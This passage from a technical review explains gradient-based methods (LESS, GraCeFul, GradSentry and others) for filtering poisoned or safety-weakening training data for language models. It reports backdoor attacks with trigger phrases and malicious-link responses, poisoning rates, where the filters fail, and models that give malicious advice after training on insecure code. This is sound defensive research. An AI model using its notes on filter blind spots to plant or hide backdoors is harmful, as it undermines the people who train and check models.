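3. Compute the average gradient of a few target examples of the desired skill.
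4. Score each training example by its cosine with the target gradient, summed over the checkpoints with the learning rates as weights.
5. Train on the highest-scoring 5%. If there are several target tasks, use each example's best score.

The table shows results for Llama-2 7B on three tests: MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects), TyDiQA (questions in nine languages) and BBH (hard reasoning tasks).

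| Test | All the data | Random 5% | 5% chosen by hidden features | 5% chosen by LESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 51.6 | 46.5 | 45.0 | 50.2 |
| TyDiQA | 54.0 | 52.7 | 46.8 | 56.2 |
| BBH | 43.2 | 38.9 | 36.7 | 41.5 |

On another model, Mistral-7B, the chosen 5% beat the full dataset on all three tests. Feature similarity did worse than random choice, apparently because it matched language instead of the kind of task. For a question in Bengali, it picked Bengali examples of unrelated tasks, whereas LESS picked an English example of the same kind of task. Without the initial training, using gradients from the original Llama-2, the average score was 46.2, hardly above the 46.0 for random choice, though that version also had to use plain gradients instead of Adam steps. Computing the gradients took 48 hours on one GPU, but they can be reused for new targets. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction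 Selection* (2026) still uses LESS's similarities as input to its own selection algorithms.

LESS selects examples that help with a target skill, whether or not they are trustworthy. If the target is legal reasoning, a correct recipe scores low, while a legal answer with a wrong conclusion may score high because its format and vocabulary match. The calculation resembles the one used in trusted-set weighting, but a low score only means that an example doesn't help with the target skill. Xia and colleagues point out that two identical examples get equally high scores, so repeating a planted example doesn't lower its score.

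### Clustering backdoor examples

*Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) presents GraCeFul, a method for finding backdoors in question-answering data. In the paper's tests, 10% of the examples contain a trigger, and their responses give the correct answer followed by a sentence that tells the reader to click a malicious link. The paper compares GraCeFul with CUBE, an older method that trains a model on the poisoned data and clusters the examples by the model's last hidden features.

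GraCeFul needs no such training. It takes these steps:

1. Compute each example's gradient for the output layer.
2. Apply a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the matrix as a sum of waves of different frequencies, and keep the lowest 1/64 of them.
3. Compress the result to 32 numbers.
4. Divide the examples into two clusters by cosine similarity and discard the smaller one.

With the usual scaling, the frequency transform does not change the cosine between two gradients, so any advantage over the raw gradients must come from discarding the higher frequencies. Wu and colleagues used frequencies because earlier work suggested that models learn backdoors faster than clean patterns in that representation. To save computation, they keep only the low frequencies, which hold most of the signal's energy.

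Without a defence, the three attacks succeeded 82% to 99% of the time on Llama-2 7B. CUBE and GraCeFul both lowered this to zero on all four datasets, but CUBE also discarded many clean examples, which lowered accuracy on one dataset, WebQA, from about 47% to 38%. GraCeFul kept it at about 45%. In one WebQA test, GraCeFul missed 43 of the 340 poisoned examples, evidently too few to establish the backdoor. Its success depended on which layer's gradients it used. With those from the first attention layer, the attacks still succeeded 60% to 99% of the time.

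Step 4 works only if poisoned examples are a minority. If they were the larger cluster, GraCeFul would discard the clean data and train on the poisoned examples. It also discards a cluster even when no examples are poisoned.

### Scoring each example by its own gradient

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, avoid the comparison between examples. They measure how many directions an example's gradient contains. Any matrix is a sum of simple matrices in perpendicular directions, and its singular values give their strengths. GradSentry takes the 16 largest singular values of part of the output-layer gradient, divides each by their sum to get shares s₁ to s₁₆, and computes the normalised entropy

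H = −Σⱼ sⱼ log sⱼ / log 16.

H is 0 if the whole gradient lies in one direction and 1 if all 16 are equally strong. With two equal directions it is 0.25, with four 0.5 and with eight 0.75. GradSentry removes examples with an H above a threshold, which it sets in the valley between the low and high peaks of the score distribution, or at 0.7 if there aren't two clear peaks. The score itself doesn't depend on most examples being clean, but the threshold depends on the dataset.

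In tests with four attacks on the same four datasets, GradSentry found every poisoned example at all poisoning rates from 1% to 90%. Its average F1 was 82.38% at rates up to 5% and 98.82% at rates above 50%, where CUBE and GraCeFul fell to 50% or less.

Zhao and colleagues say poisoned examples have high entropy because the model must learn two things from them, a normal answer and the link between the trigger and the malicious text. But some of the separation may simply reflect length, because all four attacks add the same sentence to the answer, which makes every poisoned response longer. The output-layer gradient is a sum of T products, one per token, so it has at most T directions. If the loss covers only the response, a four-token answer cannot score above 0.5, whatever it contains. On FreebaseQA, a set of trivia questions, the best thresholds under full fine-tuning were about 0.756,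 equivalent to roughly eight equal directions, and many trivia answers have fewer than eight tokens. A backdoor that replaces one short answer with another would test whether length contributes to the separation.

GradSentry and GraCeFul both keep one eighth of the gradient matrix's rows and columns. GraCeFul transforms the matrix first, so it keeps the low frequencies. GradSentry doesn't use a transform, so it keeps the gradients for the weights that correspond to the first eighth of the vocabulary and the first eighth of the features.

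### What the filters remove from clean data

When recall is 100%, an F1 of 82.38% means a precision of 0.8238 / (2 − 0.8238), or about 70%, so GradSentry removes about 43 clean examples for every 100 poisoned ones. In a dataset of 10,000 examples, that is 0.4% of the clean examples if 1% of the dataset is poisoned (43 of 9,900), and about 2% if 5% is poisoned. So when poisoning is rare, few clean examples are lost despite the low precision, at least on average.

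The share of clean examples that a filter removes differs greatly between datasets. The table shows these shares, calculated from Zhao and colleagues' results for the attack that uses rare tokens as triggers and for unpoisoned datasets.

| Dataset | CUBE, 10% poisoned | CUBE, no poison | GraCeFul, 10% poisoned | GraCeFul, no poison | GradSentry, 10% poisoned | GradSentry, no poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
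| WebQA | 20% | 21% | 0% | 48% | 8.9% | 10.6% |
| FreebaseQA | 34% | 34% | 0% | 4% | 0.04% | 0.06% |
| CoQA | 44% | 43% | 0% | 22% | 0.09% | 0.06% |
| NQ | 9% | 9% | 0% | 8% | 0.6% | 0.6% |

GraCeFul removes no clean examples when the data contains a poisoned cluster, but removes up to half the data when it doesn't. GradSentry removes nearly the same share of clean examples in both cases. If that share also holds at lower levels of poisoning, GradSentry would remove 300 to 360 clean examples from WebQA along with 34 poisoned ones (1% of the data). This matters most to someone who wants to inspect the flagged examples, since about nine in ten would be clean. It also matters if the clean examples with high entropy are of a particular kind, such as long answers.

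Zhao and colleagues also tested GradSentry against attackers who know the method and try to make the gradient look normal by adding ordinary text to the prompt and more of the genuine answer to the response. GradSentry still found every poisoned example, and attack success, which had ranged from 66% to 100%, fell to zero. However, the malicious sentence remained in the response, so the test doesn't rule out an effect of length. Zhao and colleagues did not test an attacker who directly searches for poisoned text with low entropy, and they limit their claim accordingly.

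### Ordinary examples that weaken safety

Fine-tuning can also make a model more willing to help with harmful requests even when no example is harmful or deliberately planted. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment by He and colleagues in which 100 harmless-looking examples, chosen because their gradients matched those of harmful ones, raised attack success to over 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random examples. GraCeFul and GradSentry don't suit this problem because they look for a trigger paired with a fixed response.

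Reddy and colleagues instead collect 43,469 unsafe responses, the reverse of a trusted set, and remove the training examples whose gradients are most similar to those of the unsafe responses. *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* (2025) takes the same approach to datasets into which someone has slipped a few unsafe examples.

To make this fast, Reddy and colleagues compute gradients only for the last four blocks of a small model, Qwen 3 0.6B. They project each layer's gradient to a 32 × 32 matrix and approximate that by the product of two vectors, u and v, which reduces 1,024 numbers to 64. The similarity of two examples is then

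Σ (u·u′)(v·v′),

summed over the layers. As in the last-layer formula, each term is the agreement of two error signals times the similarity of two inputs. Eight GPUs processed all 939,343 examples of Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset, in about an hour.

Several models were fine-tuned on the data left after removing the 20% of examples most similar to the unsafe responses. The table shows the success rate of an automated attack that searches for a suffix to make the model comply with harmful requests. In the "language-model judge" column, another model rated the safety of each example's text.

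| Model | All data | Random 20% removed | Language-model judge | He and colleagues' gradient filter | Reddy and colleagues' filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 46.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 35.3% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 49.0% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 9.3% | 7.0% |

Removing the same amount of randomly chosen data didn't have the same effect (see the random-removal column), which is good evidence that the gradients carry information. Gradient-based removal left accuracy on general tests about the same. It also lowered the success of a second attack, which approaches the harmful request over several turns of conversation, by 3 to 7 points. Still, all the models remained fairly easy to attack. The amount removed also matters, since removing 40% on Llama 3.2 1B brought attack success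 back up to 39%.

However, an example can have a gradient similar to those of unsafe responses and still be safe. The filter removed about 40% of the examples in two subsets made to teach safe behaviour, and one of the removed examples is a plain refusal. It also tended to remove simple coding tasks and solutions in which a program had crashed. Reddy and colleagues suggest that direct answers may teach a general habit of compliance, but stress that they haven't established this. Length alone doesn't explain the pattern, since the removed examples were clearly shorter in only six of the eleven major subsets.

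In another experiment, Reddy and colleagues tried to trace a known case of harm: models fine-tuned on insecure code sometimes start giving malicious advice on unrelated subjects. They compared 6,000 insecure code examples and 6,000 matching secure ones with such advice. In a Mistral model that had already learned the behaviour, a random insecure example was more similar to the harmful advice than a random secure one 86.5% of the time. For a Qwen model the figure was 60.4%. Before training on insecure code, the figures were 43.1% for Mistral and 55.2% for Qwen, close to the 50% expected by chance, so a filter that runs before training would have missed the connection. The fine-tuned models had trained on the insecure examples but not the secure ones, so some of the difference may come from how well they fit each set.

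### Disagreement about preferences

Chat models also learn from human preferences. A person sees two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one, and a reward model learns to give that response a higher score. If h₁ and h₂ are the features of the preferred and the rejected response, the usual loss is

log(1 + exp(−w·(h₁ − h₂))).

This is the toy model's logistic regression applied to a difference of features. Swapping which option is preferred reverses the gradient's direction, as a wrong label does. Comparing each example's gradient with the average can therefore reveal random mistakes only if fewer than half the labels are wrong.

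A label that goes against the average may reflect a real minority preference rather than a mistake. If 30% of people prefer brief answers and 70% prefer detailed ones, the gradients look the same as if everyone preferred detail and 30% of the labels were wrong. A filter would then remove the minority's preferences. Recording who gave each label would help, because a real preference recurs across one person's labels more consistently than random mistakes do.

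### A constant number of poisoned documents

Before fine-tuning, a language model is pretrained on a huge collection of text, mostly from the web. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied how much of this text an attacker has to control. They pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, and added 100, 250 or 500 documents that teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

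The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. Those 250 made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Similarly, when Souly and colleagues increased the clean fine-tuning data for Llama 3.1 8B from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, a backdoor's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, though, and more complex ones may need more documents. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether these backdoors survive realistic safety training. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

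Gradient agreement depends on the share of examples that are poisoned, but the attack's success depends mostly on their number. In the toy model, planted examples that make up a share π of the data each score 100π, because their gradients agree with one another. With 1,000 clean examples, 250 planted ones each score 20 and a correct example scores 0.8. With 100,000 clean examples, the same planted ones score 0.25 and a correct example scores 1. The extra clean data moves the planted examples below the correct ones in the ranking, but does little to stop the attack.

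When the planted group makes up only 0.00016% of the data, it scores practically zero, so it no longer distorts the reference gradient. A threshold could then catch examples that teach only the backdoor. But the poisoned documents in this study began with ordinary text, which would raise their agreement with the rest. Many genuine documents, such as those in rare languages, would also score near zero. If documents have about 1,680 tokens, as the poisoned ones did, the largest model trained on about 155 million of them. If 1% of those scored near zero, the low scores would include about 6,200 genuine documents for every poisoned one.

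Clean documents don't contradict the backdoor, even when they are the overwhelming majority, because none of them contain the trigger. The documents that do contain it are all poisoned and agree with each other, so a nearest-neighbour method would treat them much like articles on an obscure subject. SEVER's search for a direction of unusual variation would not help much either. In the toy model, the group would add 0.00016 to a variance of about 0.01, and real gradients vary far more unevenly than that.

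Xia and colleagues cite two projects, from 2023 and 2024, that used gradients to choose pretraining data, but both selected text that improves a model's performance, not text that deserves trust. Zhao and colleagues say that GradSentry's use in pretraining needs further study, and Souly and colleagues leave data filtering to future work. The main uncertainty is whether the signal exists in pretraining data. A clean document of 1,680 tokens can easily fill all 16 directions, so its entropy may not differ from that of a poisoned one. Computation may be a lesser obstacle. At GradSentry's 20 to 50 milliseconds per example, 155 million documents would take 36 to 90 days on one GPU, though long documents would take more time than short questions.
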